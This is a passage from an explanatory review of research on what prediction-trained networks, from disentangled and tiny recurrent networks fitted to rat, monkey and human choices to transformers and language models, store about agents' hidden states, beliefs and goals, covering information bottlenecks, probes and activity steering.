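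The second agent was an actor-critic. It keeps a running average V of its recent rewards, whichever option they came from, and two policy variables, θ-left and θ-right, which determine how often it chooses each option. A reward better than V raises the policy variable of the chosen option and lowers the other. Suppose the agent has no preference, chooses left and receives a reward of 1. If V is 0.5, θ-left rises by 0.25 and θ-right falls by 0.25, and the probability of choosing left rises to 0.62. If V is 0.9, each changes by only 0.05, and the probability rises to 0.52. An agent that is used to good rewards learns less from another one, so V affects its later choices.

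The network again kept two latents open. The first followed V, and its only open input was the reward. The second followed the policy and had open inputs for the choice, the reward and the first latent.

The agent's equations contain three changing variables, but the network kept only two. It stored the two policy variables as one, which lost no information about the agent because θ-left always equals −θ-right. A harder test would use an agent whose internal state includes information that doesn't help predict its choices, such as the learner whose value for the unchosen option fades at its learning rate. The network should then keep a single latent, for the difference between the two values. None of Miller and colleagues' artificial agents was of this kind.

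The third agent watched pulses arrive on the left and right and had to say which side had more. It kept a running difference between the two counts and ignored further pulses once the difference reached a limit. The network, trained on 200,000 of the agent's decisions, learned to keep a single latent that tracked this difference, including its limit. It did not keep the separate counts, which were in its input but affected the agent's answer only through the running difference.

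These results depend on choosing a suitable β. Miller and colleagues fitted three networks to each agent at each of nine values from 0.00001 to 0.1. With a very large β, the networks had fewer open channels than the agent had variables and inputs, and they predicted worse. With a very small β, they typically predicted well but had more open channels than they needed. Networks with the correct structure appeared at intermediate values, and Miller and colleagues could reliably find them by choosing the simplest networks among those that predicted well. This procedure doesn't require knowing the agent's program, so researchers can also use it on animals.

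### Rats

Miller and colleagues then fitted networks to 20 rats that chose repeatedly between left and right while the chances of a reward drifted. Researchers had already built a detailed model of these rats by hand. It combines a fast reward-seeking component, a slower one that repeats earlier choices whether or not they were rewarded, and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck is about to turn.

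Each model learned from half of a rat's sessions and then predicted the other half. With β at 0.003, the disentangled networks did about as well as the hand-made model, and with β at 0.001 they did slightly better. At 0.001 they also matched an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which Miller and colleagues tuned for this task and trained without the penalty. The penalty on storage therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, at least when it was small.

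For one rat, Miller and colleagues show how the memory grows as the penalty falls. At a β of 0.03, the network has one open latent, which combines seeking rewards with repeating choices. At 0.01, it has a second, much slower latent that tracks only repetition. At 0.003, it has a third, even slower latent that depends on rewards and the repetition latent, and changes how the other two update.

The single latent at 0.03 does not correspond to any one component of the hand-made model. A predictor with a tight limit on storage can merge several of an animal's internal variables into one number that may not exist anywhere in the animal, rather than keeping some variables and dropping the rest.

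The slow latent also differs from the slow component of the hand-made model. The latent alters how the network's other latents update, while the hand-made component only adds to the preference for one side. Yet at this β the two kinds of model predict the 20 rats' choices about equally well. Miller and colleagues warn that a recovered model is not guaranteed to match the mechanism in the brain, a limitation they consider fundamental to any method that works from behaviour alone. They regard such a model as a hypothesis to test.

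More recent methods have the same problem. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two automated methods, DisCo and GeCCo, on the same tasks. For a planning task, DisCo's model combines planning ahead with repeating rewarded choices, and lowers the value of the last first-stage choice if it went unrewarded. GeCCo's model has no explicit weighting between planning and repeating, and no mechanism that directly captures the effect of the last outcome. For a learning task, both methods produced models that include forgetting, but DisCo's applies it only to the options a person did not choose, while GeCCo's applies it to all options. For the optimist and the pessimist, this kind of detail determined whether a perfect predictor had to keep one number or two.

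### Reading dopamine from a model of choices

A network trained only on an animal's choices may still contain information about the animal's internal states. Dopamine is a good test case because many researchers think that dopamine neurons respond to the reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal receives minus the value it expected. In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) trained a disentangled network to predict choices and then froze it. They then trained a small readout network to predict dopamine from the frozen network's latents and the current choice and reward.

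The first experiment used a simulated Q-learner, with its prediction errors in place of dopamine. The readout relied on the same two latents that the network used to predict choices. The next experiment used mice that chose between two options while researchers recorded dopamine neuron activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in learning from reward.

Jain and colleagues compared the network with a hand-made Q-learning model, in which the values of unchosen options decay at a separate rate, and with a naive baseline, which predicts the average dopamine response separately for rewarded and unrewarded trials. In the table, the choice score is the typical probability that a model assigned to the choice a mouse made, so 0.5 is chance. Higher choice scores and lower dopamine errors are better.

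| Model | Choice score | Dopamine error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen choice network with a dopamine readout | 0.602 | 1.66 |
| Hand-made model fitted to dopamine alone | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Naive baseline | 0.5 | 2.22 |
| Hand-made model fitted to choices alone | 0.617 | 2.94 |

The network's error is a quarter lower than the naive baseline's and about equal to that of the hand-made model fitted to dopamine. Its memory therefore seems to hold most of the information about dopamine that the hand-made model could extract from the record, although dopamine had no influence on what the network stored.

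The gap between 1.66 and 2.94 is less informative than it looks, because the readout learned from dopamine recordings while the hand-made model in the last row learned only from choices. That model had the best choice score but did worse than the naive baseline on dopamine, so its dopamine predictions may have been wrong mainly in scale. The comparison with the naive baseline is also flawed, though less so, because the readout received the current choice, which the baseline ignores. If the dopamine response depends on which side the mouse chose, some of the improvement did not come from the memory. Testing a readout that receives the current choice and reward but no latents would show how much.

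Before training the readout, Jain and colleagues reopened any latent channels that had closed during training on choices. The readout could therefore have used information that the network did not use to predict choices, which complicates what counts as the network's memory. But the readout's open channels led to the same latents that the network used for choices, so this probably mattered little.

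Despite this result, predicting choices does not always preserve such signals. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist both choose left and receive a reward of 1. The optimist expected 0.5 and the pessimist expected 0.2, so their prediction errors are 0.5 and 0.8. If the unchosen value stays the same, a perfect predictor of choices keeps both values, and the prediction error follows from them. If the unchosen value fades at the matching rate, the predictor keeps only the difference between the values, which is the same for both learners, so no readout could distinguish the two errors. A readout of dopamine can succeed when dopamine depends on variables that also affect choices.

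In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the behaviour of people and animals in a cognitive task, including their characteristic errors. They first fitted a statistical model to the responses and used it to generate more, because experiments often yield too little behaviour to train a network. The trained networks' activity matched qualitative features that other researchers had reported in neural recordings from macaque monkeys. Including the errors probably helped, because many mechanisms can produce the right answer but fewer also produce the same mistakes. Noisy agents reveal more about their rewards than perfect ones do for the same reason.

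### Networks with a handful of units

A simpler way to restrict a predictor's memory is to let it store very few numbers. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks with as few as one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people, and compared the networks with standard models from psychology. They used eight datasets from six reward-learning tasks.

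In the simplest task, two options have different chances of a reward, and these chances swap without warning. In a two-stage task, each option usually leads to one of two situations and sometimes to the other, and the chance of a reward depends on the situation. A harder version also changes which option usually leads where. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar compared the networks with more than 30 standard models of these tasks. Networks with two units best predicted the choices of two monkeys in the simplest task. Two units did about as well as any other number for four rats in the two-stage task, and four units did best for 17 mice in the harder version. A network with a given number of units always predicted choices better than every standard model that tracked the same number of variables.

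Ji-An and colleagues define the dimensionality of behaviour as the smallest number of variables that gives the best predictions. This is roughly the length of a minimal sufficient statistic written as a list of numbers. It was one or two for most individual animals in the two easier tasks. If one number is enough, it can be the strength of the animal's preference for one option over the other, as with the learner whose value for the unchosen option fades.

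When Ji-An and colleagues simulated agents with known programs, the best network had as many units as the agent had variables. Estimates for real animals are less certain, because detecting a variable with a small effect takes a lot of data. Adding units sometimes made the predictions worse, a sign that there was too little data to train the larger network. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject to outperform the standard models. In ordinary recurrent networks fitted to the choices of Miller and colleagues' rats, going from one unit to two raised the typical probability the network assigned to the rats' actual choices by about two percentage points, and going from two to thirteen added only about half a point.

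The number of units is also a poor measure of how much information they hold, since a single unit can in principle store a great deal in its decimal places. It does not determine which variables the units follow either. Miller and colleagues trained ordinary two-unit networks on their artificial agents. Each unit often followed one of the Q-learner's values, but for the actor-critic the units mixed variables that the penalised network had separated, and each unit's update depended on the other unit, the choice and the reward.

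Tiny networks can still be studied in full. In the two-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices, after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option, whereas standard models of forgetting move it towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard model, which then predicted choices almost as well as the network. If the value moves a fixed fraction of the way each time, an unrewarded choice shrinks the difference between the two values by that fraction, whatever the values are. A predictor then needs to store more than this difference only if rewarded choices require it.

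Networks fitted to people's choices needed more units than those fitted to animals' choices, and those with 5 to 20 units predicted best. The three human datasets covered 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants, but each person made only 150 to 200 choices. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to match the large network's probabilities. The human tasks had more options or more kinds of situation than the animal tasks, so the difference in units does not by itself show that people keep track of more than animals do when making the same decision.

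### What people remember about rewards

A network can predict better because it stores more or because it makes better use of what it stores. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, separated these two explanations. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time between 1 and 100 points. They started from the best hand-made learning model and replaced its parts with neural networks one at a time. They fitted each model to the choices of 690 people and tested its predictions on 86 others.

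| What the model stores | How it updates | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A value and a repetition score for each option | Fixed equations | 60.6% |
| The same | Learned, using only the chosen option's numbers | 60.8% |
| The same | Learned, using all four options' numbers | 65.4% |
| The same, plus separate memories of past rewards and past choices | Learned, using the memories | 68.3% |
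| Whatever an unrestricted recurrent network stores | Learned | 68.3% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of the improvement over the hand-made model comes from using the same numbers better, and the separate memories add about three percentage points. With these memories, the model predicts as well as the unrestricted network.

The memories hold more than a running average of rewards for each option. Some parts of the reward memory follow only the last few rewards, and others follow the whole history. The part that varies most works like sensitivity to reward. When it is high, people are much more likely to repeat a choice after a large reward than after a small one. As a result, the same reward can lead to very different forecasts after different histories, and this effect can last up to several dozen trials.

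People's responses to rising rewards show that a running average of past rewards doesn't fully explain their choices. Suppose one person chooses the same option twice and gets 40 points and then 60, while another gets 80 and then 60. A learner that averages past rewards would value the option more in the second case. But people tended to repeat a choice more when its reward had just risen. The two more flexible hybrid models reproduced this tendency, while the hand-made model and the one that only replaced its equations showed the opposite.

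Reward sensitivity also predicted how quickly people responded, although the model's training data contained no response times. Like the dopamine readout, this is evidence that a variable inferred from choices can carry information about something other than choices. But Eckstein and colleagues trained their models for accuracy, with no penalty for storing information, so the models' memories may contain details that the forecasts don't need.

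Hoxha and Urai (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Trial-to-Trial Variability in Perceptual Decision-Making*, extended the disentangled network to predict response times as well as choices. Their simulated agents accumulate evidence from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries. In one version, every choice slightly shifts the starting point for all later decisions. In the other, a choice affects only how fast evidence builds up in the next decision. Using 1,000 simulated runs of 500 decisions for each version, the network captured the changing quantity in a single latent and learned how it changed.

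When behaviour is more complicated, it is harder to tell where a network's variables came from. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) reports on 41 people whose brains were scanned while they performed a task with hidden structure at several timescales. The researchers trained a disentangled network first on artificial data from a hand-made model of these people, then on the people's own choices. The hand-made model uses a successor representation, which stores how often each situation is likely to follow from the present one. The network reproduced how people applied the general scheme of the task to new examples, and its few open latents lined up with the task's abstract structure. The latents may match this structure because people represent it, or because the network had already learned it from the artificial data. Training the network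 first on data from a rival model, and checking whether the same latents emerge, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Penalising the program

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, simplify the prediction rule rather than limit the information held in memory. In their method, DataDIVER, a language model repeatedly edits short computer programs that predict choices. It first searches for accurate programs, then simplifies them without letting accuracy fall below a set floor. The complexity measure counts the variables and operations in the code. A program may store anything as long as its code is short, so the method is closer to minimum description length than to the information bottleneck.

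Kasenberg and colleagues applied the method to five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. Overall, the most accurate programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks, but they were long and repetitive. The most simplified programs were, on average, less complex than the models experts had written by hand. Of the 58 programs the method produced across all levels of complexity, 54 predicted significantly better than the experts' models.

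For people choosing among four options, the programs at first appeared to update the chosen option's value gradually. Removing parts of the code showed that the latest reward could overwrite the old value. Eckstein and colleagues had found something similar, since their best hybrid model calculates an option's new value without using the old one. The old value is then no longer part of the statistic, much like the courier's depot. The values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards.

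Together, these two rules predict that the latest reward encourages people to repeat their choice, but that earlier rewards encourage them to switch, because they raise the values of the alternatives and no longer count towards the option just chosen. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this unusual pattern in the data and found it.

The programs discovered for rats help show whether a predictor needs a value for each option or only the difference between them. The hand-made models of two rat tasks update a single preference for one option over the other, whereas the discovered programs consistently keep a separate value for each option. All nine programs for the two-stage task did so, which let them forget rewards from unchosen options differently from rewards from chosen ones. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that this difference is detectable in behaviour. At least for these rats, good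 prediction therefore seems to require more than knowing which option a rat prefers and by how much.

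## What prediction-trained networks keep without an explicit limit

Miller and colleagues' network stored few numbers because every open channel added to its training penalty. Most networks train without such a penalty. They are trained to reduce prediction error, and that objective does not reward discarding information.

Unlike the ideal predictor, an ordinary network may therefore keep more than a minimal sufficient statistic, since training does not penalize superfluous detail, or less than a sufficient one, since its forecasts are imperfect. Only experiments can show which of these happens to a particular goal or belief. Different experiments test whether one could compute the variable from the network's activity, whether a probe can read it there, or whether the network uses it.

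### Whether training compresses by itself

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that ordinary training makes the information bottleneck's trade-off without an explicit penalty. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. According to the abstract (reprinted in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, 2022), the error first falls quickly, and then each layer slowly compresses its representation of the input. If this happened in general, ordinary networks would approach minimal sufficient statistics on their own.

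Without an explicit limit, prediction-trained networks do not seem to compress their input in general. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in 2018 in networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. A year later, Gabrié and colleagues found that such networks can compress if their input mixes relevant and irrelevant information. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can do well on new data without compressing.

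Mutual information is hard to measure in a network. Suppose that two histories produce activity of 0.6 and 0.8 in some unit early in training, and 0.96 and 0.99 later. The exact values still distinguish the histories, so no information has been lost. But if researchers round the activity to one decimal place, both later values become 1.0, and their estimate of the mutual information, I(H;T), falls. This can happen in units whose output levels off near 1, because their outputs get closer together as training pushes their inputs up. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so large inputs don't push them together in this way.

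It is still disputed whether networks compress their inputs during training. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes the evidence as inconclusive and many earlier analyses as unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear compression phases where the standard analysis shows none, but it uses a reformulated version of the trade-off, so it doesn't settle whether I(H;T) falls. A fall in I(H;T) also wouldn't show which details the network had lost. A network could lose several bits about a bookkeeper's record and still keep everything the record contained about her goal.

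### Distinctions that the next symbol does not need

Many networks learn by predicting only the next symbol, or token, in a sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, keep only what that prediction requires. At each position in the sequence, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to these numbers.

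Shai and colleagues generated the training data from small processes with hidden states, so they could calculate the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would give those states after any sequence. One process, mess3, has infinitely many classes, which form a fractal when plotted. After training, a linear map from the network's 64 numbers to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal. A map fitted on a fifth of the sequences worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point.

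In mess3, different probabilities for the hidden states also give different forecasts of the next symbol, so a network that kept only what it needs for the next forecast could have passed this test. A second process rules this out. It repeats the three-symbol pattern from the section on the information bottleneck, which is two random binary digits followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't help forecast the second, but a predictor needs to remember it to forecast the third.

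The network kept such distinctions. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart it placed each pair of the observer's 36 possible states. The true distances between the states explained 95% of the variation in the network's distances, while differences in next-symbol forecasts explained only 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the true states, because the map from the network's activity was fitted to them, but no map could have recovered distinctions that the activity lacked. The map needed the activity from all the layers together, and the last layer, which produces the forecast, represented the states poorly.

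For a recurrent network that predicts perfectly, the result would follow from a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield. Such a network passes only its memory forward, so any distinction it drops cannot be recovered for a later forecast. A transformer has access to earlier positions, so in principle it could drop a distinction at one step and work it out again at the next. The 2024 experiments suggest that transformers keep these distinctions anyway, at least in processes with three to five hidden states.

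These experiments test whether information can be read from a network, not whether the network uses it. They also concern only the hidden states of the smallest model that generates the data. Many different sets of hidden states can produce the same data, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to track only the minimal set. If they are right, a network trained on the café customer's orders would have one state for the tea drinker, whether she orders tea because she likes it or because her doctor told her to.

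### Separate entries for separate causes

A predictor has no mathematical need to store the bookkeeper's goal and her habit as two separate entries, since any reversible mixture of the two predicts as well, but training may favour separating them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols at each step. The symbols' labels did not show that each symbol had five parts. Each process had three hidden states, so a network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers to track every combination, but only ten, two per process, to track each process separately.

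The trained transformers used the smaller representation. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activity, whereas tracking all the combinations would have required 135. Each process had its own part of the activity, nearly at right angles to the others. Larger networks also used the smaller representation, even though they had ample room for all 242 numbers.

The networks at first used separate entries even when this made their forecasts worse. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some symbols with random ones. This noise links things that were independent. Suppose someone reports that two coins both landed heads, but half of all such reports are random. The probability that both are heads is then 5/8. Each coin on its own is heads with probability 3/4, and multiplying these gives only 9/16, so an observer who tracks the coins separately loses the connection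 between them. At every noise level, the transformers first settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost information.

So ordinary training can favour compact descriptions, even though it doesn't penalise the network for keeping information. A network that predicts many bookkeepers may well represent their goals and habits separately. This experiment doesn't show that it would keep distinctions it doesn't need for the next forecast, because in these processes the next forecast determines the state of each part.

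### Evidence for a hidden cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested whether 45 tiny transformers use a belief that researchers can read from them. The data came in groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause, either plus or minus, and the other two for effects. Each effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols.

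If the probability is 0.8, one plus effect makes a plus cause four times as likely as a minus cause. Two plus effects make it 16 times as likely, and a plus and a minus cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the networks' activity moved along one direction, towards plus or minus depending on the evidence, and returned to the middle when the effects disagreed. Its position along this direction did not reflect the number of effects. A rescaling step just before the output supplied that count, so a probe of this direction alone would show which cause the evidence favoured but not how strongly.

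They then pushed the activity along this direction. If the network uses this direction as a belief about the cause, the push should change two forecasts together. At a matching probability of 0.8, raising the probability of a plus cause to 0.8 should raise the probability of a plus for the remaining effect to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two forecasts closely followed this rule, so the networks use the belief roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

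For one set of symbols, the networks were never trained to predict the cause after both effects. They still combined the evidence from the two effects, but gave it too little weight when the effects agreed. The cause often appeared elsewhere in the training data, though, while a person's goal never appears in the record as its own symbol. Mohammadpour and Franke leave the study of causes that are never observed to future work.

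### Two states with the same answer

In the three-symbol process, two states with the same next forecast differed in what came later. When two states never differ in anything the network has to predict, a minimal statistic merges them, but an ordinary network need not. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) includes a small test of this. The task takes four numbers a, b, c and d from 0 to 15. An intermediate value z is the remainder of a + b + c after division by 16, and the answer is the remainder of 5z + d after division by 8. Adding 8 to z never changes the answer. If d is 1, for example, both z = 4 and z = 12 give 5.

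Belay trained three transformers on the answers alone, and all three learned the task perfectly. He then trained linear probes on the activity at 20 places in one of them. The best probe distinguished z from z + 8 with 50.39% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had dropped the distinction would be expected to give this result.

But the probes also did poorly on the remainder of z after division by 8, which does affect the answer. The best probe identified it only 45.54% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The network may never compute z, since it can get the answer by adding 5a, 5b, 5c and d directly. It may also hold the distinction in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Belay draws no conclusion beyond the one network and the probes he tried. The result is weak evidence that networks discard information that doesn't affect their answers.

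### Grouping states by what can come next

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to draw some conclusions rather than others from limited data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to investigate what trained networks treat as the same. They took networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained them a little further on small artificial datasets, each of which gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1. If a network generalises according to the board position, it should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and over many datasets it should often give different labels to different boards.

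The networks' top prediction was a legal Othello move more than 99% of the time. Yet they often treated different boards alike, especially boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in a simpler task, in which a walker on a row of five squares can step left, step right or stay, but cannot leave the row. The three middle squares therefore allow the same moves. The table gives the transformers' scores for telling different states apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

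| | States with the same legal next moves | States with different legal next moves |
|---|---|---|
| Row of five squares | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Othello | 0.458 | 0.625 |

Four other types of network showed the same gap in both tasks. The walker chooses at random among its legal moves, so the three middle squares give the same forecast of the next move and differ only in later forecasts, like the first digit in the three-symbol process. The transformer merged these squares only partially. It still distinguished them much of the time, though less reliably than it distinguished squares with different legal moves. The result therefore conflicts less with the 2024 experiments on belief states than it first appears to.

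The two methods also measure different things. A linear map can pick out a distinction even if little else depends on it. Vafa and colleagues' test shows which distinctions a network relies on when it learns something new from a hundred examples, but not which ones it uses in its original forecasts. With more data, the Othello transformer could use its information about the board. After further training to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier training on moves.

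In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. The formulas fitted to its force predictions differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and none resembled Newton's law of gravity.

The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a small planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the record may have lacked the information needed to recover the law. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do reveal their masses, and the law still came out wrong. Newton's forces explain the orbits, much as a goal explains a person's actions. But a predictor can forecast positions without representing forces as such, and a network that predicts a person's actions may likewise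 lack anything that works as a goal in new tasks.

### The strength of a chess player

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a trait of the agents being predicted, whereas the earlier examples concern processes and boards. He trained transformers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games between people on Lichess. The games included no ratings, so a network could infer a player's strength only from the moves, much as the predictor of many walkers inferred each walker's goal.

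Karvonen trained linear probes to separate games where the white player was rated below 1550 from games where White was rated above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time in a 16-layer network and 88.6% of the time in an 8-layer network. Probes on networks with random weights reached 69.3% and 70.2%, because an untrained network still passes on some of the text it receives, which contains clues to the players' strength. Training accounts for the other 20 points or so.

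The gap between the two groups makes the task easier than it sounds, because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen trained a probe to predict the rating itself, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

To find out whether the network uses this information, he averaged its activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference. He then added this difference to the activity, or subtracted it, while the network played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. The table gives the 16-layer network's win rate, counting draws as half a win.

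| | Normal start | Start after 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unchanged | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| Difference added | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Difference subtracted | 11.9% | 5.9% |

Subtracting the difference could have lowered the win rate simply by damaging the network, although at least 98% of its moves were still legal. The improvement after a random start is harder to explain as damage. Twenty random moves look like very weak play, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as weak. A network that predicts weak play from there will play weakly itself, and adding the difference restores much of its strength.

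This is good evidence that the network uses an estimate of strength. Winning more often shows only that the moves got better, so a more direct test would check whether the altered network's forecasts match the moves of real players with the corresponding ratings. Strength is also neither a goal nor a belief. All the players want to win, so that goal can be part of the network's fixed rule.

### A network trained on human choices

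Centaur is the largest attempt to predict people in this way. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created it by further training an existing language model on written records of psychology experiments, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models in nearly all the experiments. Its internal activity also matched recordings of human brain activity more closely after this training.

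The match with brain activity, like the dopamine readout in the previous section, is evidence about what one can read from the network. It suggests that some of what Centaur stores to predict choices also varies with people's brain activity. It doesn't show which mental variables are responsible or whether Centaur's predictions depend on them.

Critics suspect that the forecasts depend largely on people's tendency to repeat their choices. A predictor given someone's earlier choices can do well by predicting more of the same, whatever the task. Critics also report that Centaur fails to adjust properly when the instructions change, and one critique calls it "a model without a theory".

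These objections are not equally serious. A predictor of choices can reasonably rely on runs, because choices come partly from a habit of repeating oneself, and the bookkeeper's case showed that knowing a habit can improve a forecast more than knowing a goal. The failure with new instructions is more serious. Someone told to pick the worse option instead of the better one will immediately choose differently, and a predictor that has stored only the person's recent choices cannot foresee this. Such a predictor may be close to sufficient for the original experiments, but not for a target that includes other instructions. The lack of a theory is to be expected, since a network can predict accurately and hold a person's goal in some form without anyone knowing where the goal is held or what it does there.

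### Beliefs that a network holds but barely uses

A language model that plays a game also has to predict its opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares what three such models seem to represent about their opponents with how they play. In the simplest game, both players choose A or B simultaneously in each round, and the prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier moves. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the prompt does not state. Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to read this probability from the model's activity just before it chose.

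For four of five hidden quantities across three kinds of game, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to questions about the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had always made the best choice given the probability decoded from their activity. Llama 3.1 70B closed only about a third of the gap between random play and the best possible play, and acting on the decoded probability would have closed 96.2% of the rest.

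This is a wide gap between what one can read from a network and what the network uses, but it may be less strange than the word "belief" makes it look. The opponent's probability of choosing A is roughly the share of rounds in which it chose A, and the prompt lists every round. A simple linear predictor given only the prompt did nearly as well as the probe at estimating this probability. So the activity may hold little more than a tally of past moves, which the model never uses to make a decision. For other quantities, such as the best strategies that follow from the payoffs, the simple predictor did little better than chance while the probes did much better, so the models had done some computation to get them.

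Sobotka and colleagues also pushed the models' activity towards a different belief about the opponent. In the simple game, this moved the models' choices towards those they made against an opponent who really was different, but only in around 70% of trials (chance is 50%). In a poker game, one model stayed at about chance.

Weak effects of this kind may partly come from the method, which adds a fixed direction to the activity. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked a smaller Llama model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activity for the seven possible answers lay around a loop, and distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.99 with differences between the model's output probabilities. Moving the activity along the loop from one day to another took the model's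 answer through the days in between, but moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours, because the line crossed the middle of the loop, where the model's activity never normally goes. Adding a fixed direction to change a model's belief about an opponent could fail for the same reason. The calculation of lost earnings avoids this problem because it doesn't change the activity.

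A model can also choose well without the belief that researchers look for. In another version of the simple game, the opponent was one of two types, and Sobotka and colleagues varied how hard it was to tell which. In the hardest condition, the types differed only in their payoffs, and the probes sometimes identified the type little better than chance. Yet the two larger models chose the best response more often there than in the easier conditions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models may have based their choices directly on the opponent's past moves and their own payoffs. The best response depends on the opponent's likely next move, and a player who can estimate that from past moves does not need to know what the opponent wants.
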